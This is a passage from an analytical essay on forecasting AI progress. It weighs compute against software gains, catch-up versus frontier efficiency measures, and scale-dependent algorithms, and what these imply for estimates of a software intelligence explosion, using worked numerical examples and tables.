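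The disclosure also shows that Aschenbrenner's projection has been less accurate for compute than for abilities. A run of 10^26 operations is 2.5 to 12.5 times the estimate for GPT-4, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs more compute than GPT-4 did. He had expected 2 to 3 OOMs more by the end of 2027. Anthropic's largest models may have used more, which would be consistent with Kaplan's statement, and Nesov suspects that they did. But even 3 × 10^26 operations would be 0.9 to 1.6 OOMs above GPT-4. Either software must have contributed more than Aschenbrenner expected, or each OOM must have increased ability more than he expected.

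These two explanations affect a forecast differently. Suppose a forecaster counts 3.5 OOMs of compute and 1.5 OOMs of software between two models released four years apart, then learns that the newer model used a quarter of the estimated compute. The compute part of the jump shrinks by 0.6 OOMs, to 2.9, unless the estimate for the older model was also four times too high, in which case the errors cancel.

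The effect depends on where the software figure came from. If the forecaster took it from separate experiments on training methods, it stays at 1.5 and the total falls to 4.4. The gap in ability between the models hasn't changed, so each OOM must account for about 14% more ability than before. If the forecaster instead got the total by estimating that the old methods would have needed 100,000 times the compute to match the newer model, the total stays at five OOMs, the ability per OOM doesn't change, and the missing 0.6 OOMs of compute are counted as software progress.

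| | Compute (OOMs) | Software (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) | Jumps in a six-OOM gain | Jumps from one year of software progress at ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| Corrected, with software measured separately | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.36 | 0.85 |
| Corrected, with the total measured from performance | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.20 | 1.05 |

The last column shows ten times the normal yearly rate of software progress, divided by the total size of the jump. This calculation ignores diminishing returns. In the bottom row, 2.1 OOMs over four years is 0.525 a year, so a tenfold speed-up gives 5.25 OOMs in a year, or 1.05 jumps.

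Kaplan's remark about algorithmic progress fits the bottom row best. In that row, the correction doesn't change a forecast that starts from six OOMs, but it raises a forecast that starts from a speed-up in software research by 40%. Making both adjustments in full, by crediting each OOM with more ability and also moving all of the missing compute to software, would count the same 0.6 OOMs twice.

Compute also still matters. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. Some of that presumably went on serving customers, but a company can keep each training run small and still spend heavily on the experiments that make those runs efficient. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for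 AI research. If the extra software progress depended on a rapidly growing budget for experiments, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might not sustain that progress.

### A rough analogy or a bare number

Defenders of the method can reply that a rough analogy is better than a number alone. A reader told that a millionfold increase in effective compute resembles the change from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at least learns that it would be a very large change. Aschenbrenner concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", and he presents his extrapolation as rough and qualitative.

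He can also point out that people who ignored the trend have often guessed too low. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions. The best score rose from about 5% to 50% in that time, far above the upper end of their range. This is a fair argument against relying on intuition, but it doesn't show that anyone counting OOMs would have predicted 50%.

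The reply is reasonable as long as the analogy only has to convey size. Even after allowing for unhobbling and a fourfold error in compute, six OOMs are about 0.8 to 1.5 times the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is more than a routine upgrade. The analogy is much less useful for predicting what a system could do after a jump of that size from the level of the best human researchers, because GPT-2, the starting point of the earlier jump, had trouble counting to five.

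## Checking whether gains at fixed performance also raise the frontier

Most estimates of software progress compare how much compute it took to reach the same performance at two dates. If a new model matches a two-year-old one with a hundredth of the training compute, training has become 100 times as efficient, or tenfold a year. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion also assume that a developer who uses the better methods with the original amount of compute should get a model as good as one trained by the old methods with 100 times as much.

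Efficiency gains measured at fixed performance could overstate or understate progress at the frontier. Some techniques reduce the compute needed to copy existing models without helping anyone build a better one. Others produce abilities that the old methods might never have reached with any amount of compute.

### Measuring down and measuring up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes between measuring efficiency "down" and "up". Measuring down means calculating how much less compute is now needed to reach an old level of performance, which is the catch-up gain. Measuring up means calculating how much more compute the old method would need to match the best current performance. This expresses the frontier gain in units of compute, where the frontier gain is the rise in the best capability achievable with a fixed amount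 of compute.

The two measurements agree only if the old and new scaling curves are parallel. Suppose they aren't, and that a model's score depends on its training compute C as follows:

old score = 10 × log₁₀(C / 10^20)

new score = 12 × log₁₀(C / 10^20)

Suppose also that 10^25 FLOP is the largest run anyone can afford. The old method then scores at most 50 and the new one at most 60.

| Score | Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
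|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.2x |
| 50 (old frontier) | 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.8x |
| 60 (new frontier) | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10x |

The gain is about 2.2x when measured down at a score of 20 and 10x when measured up from the new frontier. Both figures are correct because the curves spread apart as compute grows.

The choice matters when a forecaster converts the gain back into capability. In this example, the developer gained 10 points at a fixed budget. Multiplying the tenfold up-gain, which is one OOM, by the old method's 10 points per OOM gives the right answer. So does multiplying the 0.83 OOMs measured at the old frontier by the new method's 12 points per OOM. But a forecaster who measured efficiency at a score of 20 would find a gain of only 0.33 OOMs and predict a rise of 3 or 4 points.

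The curves can also converge at higher scores. If a new technique cut the compute needed for a score of 20 by a factor of ten but made no difference at a score of 50, measuring the compute saved at the lower score would show a large gain even though the frontier hadn't moved.

The up-gain is infinite if the old method can never reach the new level. Let x be the number of OOMs above 10^20 FLOP, and suppose the old method's score is 60x/(x + 1). It still scores 50 at 10^25 FLOP, but it never reaches 60, however much compute it gets. If a new method scores 55 with 10^25 FLOP, the old one would need 10^31 to match it, so the up-gain is a millionfold. If the new method scores 59, the up-gain is 10^54, and if it scores 60, the up-gain is infinite, even though 60 is only five points better than 55. A huge up-gain may just mean that the old method had almost stopped improving, so it is a poor guide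 to how much more the new system can do.

Measuring gains at the frontier is also difficult, because it requires knowing how an old method would have performed in a far larger run than any it was used for. Researchers usually train a series of small models with the old method and extrapolate the curve, which could easily miss a point at larger scales where the method stops improving. Many of these curves track pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan notes, doesn't reflect reinforcement learning.

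### Estimates of the annual gain

The standard historical figure, about 3x a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Its statistical model assumes that software quality grows exponentially and depends only on the date, so every company's methods in a given year count as equally good. Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, now calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's essay on software progress. Ho adds that, according to Parker Whitfill, it could bias the result in either direction, and the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x.

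A later estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Each family contains four models of different sizes that share a training recipe, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

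The result depends heavily on k. Using only the LLaMA 2 family gives 4x a year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. The confidence intervals for the three families run from 1x to 50x. A low k raises the estimate because it means that compute explains less of the observed progress and that each point of capability is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

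More importantly for a forecast, the paper assumes k is the same for every method and at every scale. This makes the curves parallel, so measuring down and measuring up must give the same answer. The sixfold figure therefore can't show whether the frontier gained more or less than older abilities did. The paper acknowledges this and says there wasn't enough data to test the assumption.

They also report the gain in units of capability. At fixed training compute, better software would raise the frontier by about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The actual frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so software alone would provide roughly half of that rise. This estimate is less sensitive to k than the compute multiplier is. Its central values run from 0.26 to 0.40 across the three families, a much narrower spread than the multiplier's 4x to 20x.

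*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. For each of several capability levels, Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average weighted by how much Scher trusted each level was about 60x.

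The individual slopes ranged from about 2x a year at one performance level to 30,000x a year at another. One reason is that companies differ in efficiency at any given time. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as a monthly trend would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

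A critic made the related objection that Scher's result came mostly from two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that Meta and xAI used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and it is easy to improve on a wasteful model. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

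In reply, Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57x (the unrounded figure) to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. Rates were also between 16x and 26x at three levels where neither model appeared. This led the critic to withdraw the claim that the two models drove the result.

The critic still thought the figure overstated the real savings, because later models are better tuned to benchmarks and often reason for longer before answering. Scher expected a gain of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, and the critic expected a similar gain of about 13x on the same measure.

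Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was the tenfold annual gain mentioned earlier, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. It covers all training, including post-training, and takes the other estimates into account. It rests partly on a comparison between two models trained with about the same compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. gpt-oss-20b scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Converting the difference in scores into compute, using the trend among GPT models that don't reason at length, gives a gain of 2x to 5x a year. This comparison comes closer to measuring gains at the frontier than most of the evidence does, but GPT-3's compute budget was far below what a frontier model uses now.

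| Data | Method | Annual gain | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | About 3x | 0.48 |
| Benchmarks, with LLaMA families | Statistical model with parallel curves | About 6x | 0.78 |
| Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | Fitted lines | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| All training, early 2026 | Expert judgement | About 10x | 1.0 |

These four results aren't independent, because Ho led the first two studies and made the last estimate, and Scher relied on Epoch AI's figures for training compute. The higher numbers come from more recent data that includes some post-training, so part of the difference could be a real acceleration. But the highest range also comes from the method that measures catch-up most directly, which is a reason to look at how old abilities come to require less compute.

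### How old abilities become cheaper

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is the clearest case of a gain at fixed performance that doesn't raise the frontier. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Measured by the compute saved at roughly the same performance, this is a gain of more than 30x. But someone had to train BERT first, and DistilBERT was still slightly worse. If the largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with much less compute without giving developers a way to train a better model with 10^25 FLOP. Most estimates also leave out the larger model's training compute, which makes the gain look even larger.

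Distillation probably isn't the whole explanation. Some of the studies exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress, although companies often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Distillation might also sometimes raise the frontier. A developer can let a model think for a long time about hard problems, then train a new model to reach the same answers quickly. If the new model also gets further when it thinks for a long time, the developer can repeat the process. Whether this keeps working depends on whether the developer can tell which answers are right.

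Better data is harder to classify. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that it accounts for most of the measured gain. As Epoch AI summarises the argument, developers have moved from messy web text to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text, show how much this approach can improve a small model.

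Synthetic data from a stronger model works much like distillation because it passes on existing abilities, whereas new problems from human experts can teach a model to do things no earlier model could. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) is sceptical of most claims about fast algorithmic progress but accepts that better data improves the best models. He reasons that companies would otherwise hardly spend billions of dollars a year on expert data. He expects the improvement to show up more on benchmarks and in applications than in perplexity. An estimate based on loss could therefore miss a frontier gain, while one based on benchmarks could count many abilities copied from stronger models as frontier progress.

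Tuning to benchmarks is a further problem, because a small model trained on material that resembles the test can match an older model's score without matching its general ability. Epoch AI applies only a small discount for tuning, because models generalise to some extent, but says it doesn't know exactly how large the discount should be. The choice of tests also matters. The index Scher used gives a lot of weight to tasks where a model acts as an agent, which hardly anyone trained for in early 2023, so older models look weaker on it than they did to people using them at the time.

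Higher running costs offset some of the apparent saving in training compute. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer model performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of roughly 40x a year. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and wrote many more tokens to reach its answers. An estimate of the cost of completing a task should include both training and running the model.

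Engineering for particular chips can also inflate the estimates. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that software efficiency was improving about 4x a year. Byrnes points out that this rate would multiply efficiency 16,000-fold in seven years, and suspects that some of the gain is counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and at first gets only 40% across the larger cluster. If its engineers bring that back to 60%, they have made a 1.5x improvement. Counting it as a software gain would count it twice, because the figures for compute growth already include the full benefit of the new chips.

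Gains of this kind are also limited to 2.5x, or 0.4 OOMs, when starting from 40% utilisation, even with perfect engineering and any number of automated engineers. Byrnes admits in the essay to having no experience training language models, so the suspicion about Amodei's figure is only a guess about how Amodei counted.

Byrnes also warns against treating similar numbers as confirmation of each other. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year is close to Amodei's 4x and the 2024 paper's 3x, but it is about the compute needed to run a model of a given quality, and Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it.

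A much lower catch-up rate comes from a small project called nanochat. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that roughly 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100x, or about 1.9x a year, close to what Patel and Han found in their small-scale experiments.

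This is far below 16x, perhaps partly because GPT-2 is such a weak model to match. In the worked example, the gain was also smallest at the lowest score. The comparison doesn't test the reasoning models behind much of the recent progress.

### Should forecasters adjust the figures up or down?

Researchers disagree about how to count new capabilities in r, Forethought's measure of the returns to research effort, and the choice has a large effect on forecasts of an explosion. The estimate starts from image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Tom Davidson and his co-author double this to 2.8 to account for models becoming more capable, as well as needing less compute to train.

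The factor of 2 is Forethought's exchange rate between training efficiency and extra copies, described earlier. A developer with twice the training efficiency can train a smarter model, which is worth about one and a half doublings of the number of copies. The model also needs √2 times less compute to run, which is worth another half a doubling.

It then raises r to 4 to include post-training, and lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no larger hardware to design methods for, and to 1.2 because discoveries get harder over time. Each step changes r roughly in proportion, so the final value depends heavily on the initial doubling. Without that doubling, r would end at about 0.6 and progress would slow down, while an initial factor of 4 would give about 2.4 and make progress speed up much more sharply.

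Kokotajlo and Lifland think that a factor of 2 is too small. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, who could study for billions of years without becoming as good as the best chess engines. If old training methods are similarly limited, no amount of compute would give them some new abilities, and measuring up would give an infinite gain.

The example shows that a learner can stop improving however long it studies, but it is less convincing as a comparison with old training methods. Carlsen would have the same brain for all those billions of years, while a developer with more compute can train a larger model as well as train for longer. Chess engines also examine an enormous number of positions for each move, so some of their advantage comes from compute at run time. And an infinite up-gain can correspond to quite a small difference in ability, as the scores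 of 55 and 60 showed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate of r is about 4. To get it, they estimated how long human researchers would need to improve an AI from the level of a median researcher at a leading AI company to the level of the best one. They guess this would take five years, after about ten years of earlier research, so cumulative effort would grow by half, or 0.58 doublings. They also guess that the better AI would make research about five times as productive, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives 4. If the same improvement took ten years, r would be 2.3. Forethought would have to raise its first factor from 2 to nearly 7 to move its estimate from 1.2 to 4 without changing anything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast relies substantially on intuition.

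The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Forethought's factor of 2 is a judgement about how much a smarter model is worth compared with extra copies. It assumes that a measured doubling of efficiency also doubles effective compute at the frontier, which is true only if the curves are parallel. If they spread apart, r should be raised further, as Kokotajlo and Lifland say. If catch-up gains come mostly from copying stronger models, r should be lowered. Valuing smarter models more highly doesn't settle which case holds.

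The reduction for fixed hardware deals with part of this question. OpenAI's study of image recognition kept performance fixed at AlexNet's level and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's analysis of the same field, which didn't hold performance at one old level, found a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5x a year. Forethought attributes the difference to growing hardware, which let researchers find methods that only worked at the new scales. That opportunity would disappear in a software explosion, so Forethought multiplies r by 9/16. This almost cancels the earlier doubling of r, since 2 × 9/16 is about 1.1.

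This comparison suggests that measuring gains at an old performance level can miss much of the improvement, which supports Kokotajlo and Lifland. But the extra gain came while compute was growing, so sceptics can reasonably say that automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips wouldn't get it. Experiments would need to settle whether an algorithm's benefit depends on the size of the training run.

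Sceptics also expect the frontier to gain less than catch-up figures suggest, because followers have advantages that leaders lack. A follower knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader got it, and can often train on the leader's outputs. The leading AI has no stronger model to copy. Epoch AI's essay adds that methods that greatly improve performance with the same training compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found more of them already.

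Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that frontier capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training runs. This is the most direct evidence against the extreme view that software progress only reduces the compute needed for existing abilities. It is still hard to turn this improvement into a multiplier, because models also reason for longer than they used to and companies have been spending more on experiments.

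A forecaster can account for the disagreement by multiplying the catch-up gain, in OOMs, by a factor f. A gain of six OOMs based on catch-up rates becomes three OOMs at the frontier if f is 0.5, and twelve if f is 2. The right value depends on the performance level at which the catch-up rate was measured. In the worked example, f is 3 for a gain measured at a score of 20, but only 1.2 for one measured at the old frontier. Rates from recent, capable models should therefore need less correction for spreading curves than rates from GPT-2, although they may need more for distillation. Nobody has measured f for current language models, so forecasts that start from catch-up rates should give results for values both above and below 1.

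## Allowing for algorithms whose benefit depends on scale

Some training methods give a larger compute-equivalent gain in large training runs than in small ones. This makes software progress harder to forecast, because almost every measurement of it comes from years when training runs were growing quickly. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed, so a rate measured in those years may not continue.

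Scale-dependence could also explain why measured progress looks so fast. Epoch AI's essay on software progress compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If training efficiency grew tenfold a year, it should have risen about a millionfold in that time. But the two models have fairly similar designs, and it is hard to find enough new ideas in DeepSeek-V3 to explain such a large gain. Better data probably accounts for part of it. A few old ideas may also have become more valuable as training runs grew.

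### How a gain can grow without new ideas

Suppose the removable part of the loss is k₁C^(−a) with an old method and k₂C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute. The old method needs a run g times as large to match the new one when

k₁(gC)^(−a) = k₂C^(−b), so g = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with the size of the run. If a = 0.075 and b = 0.1, g grows as the cube root of C, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain ten times as large. Measured against the old method, three OOMs of extra compute then become four OOMs of effective compute, and the fourth looks like software progress even though the software hasn't changed.

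*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group at MIT, gives a more realistic version of this example, in which a series of modern language models all share one design and training compute grows about fourfold a year. The models' efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

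### Where the past gains came from

The MIT group wanted to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started with ablations, in which they undid one improvement in a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the improvements were small. The choice of how to change the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5%. Replacing an older optimiser with AdamW gave a 1.67x gain, and a better way of rescaling the numbers inside the network gave about 1.9x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers, predicts 21.7x, but making all the changes together gave only 7.9x. Even with generous allowances for improvements the group couldn't test, the total at small scale stayed below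 100x.

They then trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM. The curves for the two transformers were nearly parallel, so the later improvements gave about the same gain at every scale tested. The LSTM's curve was flatter. In the paper's first version, the modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to the scale of notable models in 2017 gave a gain of 91 times.

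The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that both should grow about equally, to roughly 3.2 times their previous size. Kaplan's rule works well for small runs and gets steadily worse for larger ones. The MIT group's formula puts the gain from switching rules at about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7x at 10^23. These estimates assume that developers followed the first rule and then the second, which is unclear for many models.

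The group has since revised the paper, and its estimates for 2023 have fallen by about half:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer over LSTM, smallest runs | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| Transformer over LSTM at 2017 scale | 91x | 77x |
| Transformer with Kaplan's rule over LSTM, 2023 | 725x | 352x |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's, 2023 | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| Everything else, 2023 | 2.6x | 2.6x |
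| Total, 2023 | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Share of the OOMs from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

In both versions, two changes account for nearly 90% of the orders of magnitude. The revised total is still about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x it was meant to explain. The 22,000x estimate is very uncertain, so a close match would only be weak confirmation.

The main weakness is that the group's runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, but the estimates extend to about 10^23. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute, so a small error in the slope of its scaling curve could change the result a great deal. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the group acknowledges that similar work on LSTMs might narrow the gap.

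The experiments also leave out data and post-training, which have produced much of the recent progress. Better data might make the curve steeper too, so we can't assume that the benefit of these missing improvements is independent of scale.

### Mixture-of-experts and other methods

The 2.6x from "everything else" includes a 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The group took the 2x figure from other papers and treated it as the same at every scale, but later evidence suggests that the gain grows with scale.

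Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers on this. One estimates a gain of 7x over ordinary transformers at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a gain of 20x at only 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but in both papers the gain grows with compute. Replacing 2x with 7x in the revised figures would raise the 2023 total to about 11,800x, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97% of its orders of magnitude.

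Mixture-of-experts models also need more training text. A commenter in *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the MIT paper, cites experiments in which using one-eighth of the network at a time gave a 3x gain and using one thirty-second gave 6x. To get the full gain, the models needed 3 and 6 times as many tokens per parameter in use, respectively. Comparisons that give mixture-of-experts and dense models the same amount of text per parameter would therefore underestimate the gain.

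The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can strengthen whatever worked, so the method may do little for small models. Forethought's notes also mention studies in which small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But while the MIT group measured how the compute-equivalent gain from transformers changes with scale, nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning.

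Some methods become less useful in larger runs. Forethought's notes cite *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Small experiments could therefore lead to an estimate of a method's benefit that is too high or too low for a frontier model, depending on the method.

### If training runs had stopped growing

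Forethought's notes use the first version of the MIT paper to compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had been held at 10^18 FLOP, the same methods would have improved efficiency only 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months.

The MIT paper's first version estimates only 20x progress at 10^18 FLOP, which would mean a doubling time of roughly two years. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate of 91x for the transformer alone at 2017 scale, which is only slightly above 10^18 FLOP, so 155x seems more plausible.

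Whether fixing the hardware halves the rate of software progress depends on the level at which it is fixed. The paper's compute trend reaches about 10^23 FLOP in 2025. If developers could have trained at 10^23 FLOP throughout, and had found the same methods, they would also have ended up with a gain of 21,400x.

| Training compute, 2017–2025 | Total gain | OOMs | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
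| Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155x | 2.2 | 13 months |
| Growing to about 10^23 FLOP | 21,400x | 4.3 | 7 months |
| Fixed at 10^23 FLOP | 21,400x | 4.3 | 7 months |

The timing would have been very different, though. With compute fixed at 10^23, the transformer would have brought nearly three OOMs in 2017 and Chinchilla's rule about one more in 2022. All the other improvements would have added about 0.4 OOMs over eight years. Because compute was growing, the gains from these two advances looked like steady progress instead of two jumps.

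An explosion would start with hardware fixed at a high level, so automated researchers would get the full benefit of any scale-dependent method they discovered. But they would lose the extra benefit that existing methods would have given as training runs grew. Their progress would depend on how often they could find something as good as the transformer, and two big discoveries in eight years are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

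A company with fixed hardware could also make its largest training run larger, by training for longer or moving chips from other work. If that made the run ten times as large, a method whose gain grows as the cube root of compute would give 2.2 times the gain. The company can only do this a few times before it runs out of chips to move, and it would have fewer left for experiments.

### The comparison with image recognition

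In Forethought's paper on its simulation, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden already allow for fixed hardware by multiplying r by 9/16 (about 0.56), the ratio of the two image-recognition doubling times described earlier. The nine-month doubling time comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), which covers more than a hundred models.

The language-model figures give a similar ratio. A 155x gain is 2.2 OOMs and a 21,400x gain is 4.3 OOMs, so progress at the lower level of compute was about 0.51 times as fast. Using this ratio would lower Forethought's median r only from 1.2 to about 1.1, but using the 20x figure would lower it to about 0.6, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

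The agreement between 0.56 and 0.51 is probably partly luck. The image-recognition comparison fixes performance at AlexNet's level in only one of its two studies. The language-model comparison fixes compute at 10^18 FLOP, and choosing 10^16 or 10^20 would have given a different ratio. The two image-recognition studies also used different data and methods, so hardware growth may not explain the whole difference between them.

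Still, the reduction partly addresses a criticism in Epoch AI's essay that existing models of an explosion don't explicitly count larger training runs as a source of software progress. Forethought allows for this effect, but only with a rough multiplier.

### Discovering methods in small experiments

Automated researchers would also have to find these methods. If a method's benefit appeared only in the largest runs, each test would use a large part of a company's compute, so having millions of AI researchers wouldn't help much.

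The guest essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, concludes that the most important scale-dependent advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. It credits those advances with gains of 10x to 50x. It also describes work by a University of Chicago group, which found that three improvements that work at any scale together gave a 3.5x gain on a small version of GPT-2.

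A LessWrong commenter on the Epoch AI essay disputes this conclusion. The three largest advances the essay covers were the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. The papers that introduced them used runs of only about 10^19 FLOP, around seven OOMs below frontier runs. A method's gain can vary with scale and still be predictable, because researchers can test it at several small sizes and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute.

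This is a good objection, and the MIT paper's experiments support it. Those experiments showed the transformer's steeper curve with models of under 30 million parameters, trained on eight graphics chips. But the researchers already knew which method to examine. The commenter also concedes that very large advances are probably easier to spot than typical ones, and that modern methods may be less predictable.

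Some ideas also fail when developers scale them up. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, however carefully researchers had tested it.

### Slower progress, or methods nobody has found yet

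Forethought's notes give two opposite interpretations of what this scale dependence means for a software intelligence explosion. The more obvious one is that progress would be slower than past rates suggest. If much of the measured improvement came from training old methods at larger scales, researchers were discovering less each year than it seemed, so speeding up their work would give a smaller gain.

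On the other interpretation, each increase in compute makes a new group of methods worthwhile. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP might yield many methods that are useless at 10^27. Those methods would also be easier to notice. Forethought's notes give the example of a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, a difference no researcher could miss.

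LessWrong commenters disagree about the MIT paper in much the same way. One concludes that a software-only explosion is unlikely or would be slow. Another replies that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody can know what a third would do.

The first interpretation has better support because it relies on gains that researchers have at least partly measured. The second requires undiscovered methods that are very good and that AI researchers could find with a fixed stock of chips. Still, the second interpretation is a good reason for wide error bars. It also implies that an explosion that begins later, with more hardware, could be larger than one that begins now, even if the AI researchers are equally capable.

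Neither interpretation applies very well to data. Epoch AI's essay suggests that an explosion might come simply from building better environments for reinforcement learning. It also says that better data probably explains more of the past year's progress than scale-dependent algorithms do, because training compute hardly grew. If so, the historical rate should be reduced by less than the MIT paper implies.

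### Fewer OOMs or different OOMs

A forecaster might need to correct how fast OOMs arrive, how much ability each OOM adds, or both.

The correction to the arrival rate applies to forecasts that multiply a past rate of software progress by a speed-up. A gain of 21,400x in eight years is 0.54 OOMs a year, and a gain of 155x over the same period is 0.27. If automated researchers worked ten times as fast as human ones, these rates would rise to 5.4 and 2.7 OOMs a year, before any allowance for diminishing returns. Applying the correction to a forecast that starts with Forethought's r of 1.2 would count it twice, because that figure already includes the factor of 9/16. A forecast that assumes six OOMs at the frontier doesn't need the correction either.

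The correction to the value of an OOM is a change of units, because effective compute can be measured against different methods. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a method's gain over an older one grows as the cube root of compute. Developers increase compute a thousandfold without changing the method, and the model's score rises by 40 points. Effective compute has grown by four OOMs measured against the old method, worth 10 points each, but by three OOMs measured against the current method, worth about 13.3 points each.

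Automated researchers then make training a thousand times as efficient as it is with the current method. If the trend continues, the score should rise by another 40 points, but a forecaster who mixes the two units will predict only 30:

| Reference method | Past gain | Points per OOM | New gain | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method throughout | 4 OOMs | 10 | 4 OOMs | 40 points |
| Current method throughout | 3 OOMs | 13.3 | 3 OOMs | 40 points |
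| Old for the past, current for the new gain | 4 OOMs | 10 | 3 OOMs | 30 points |

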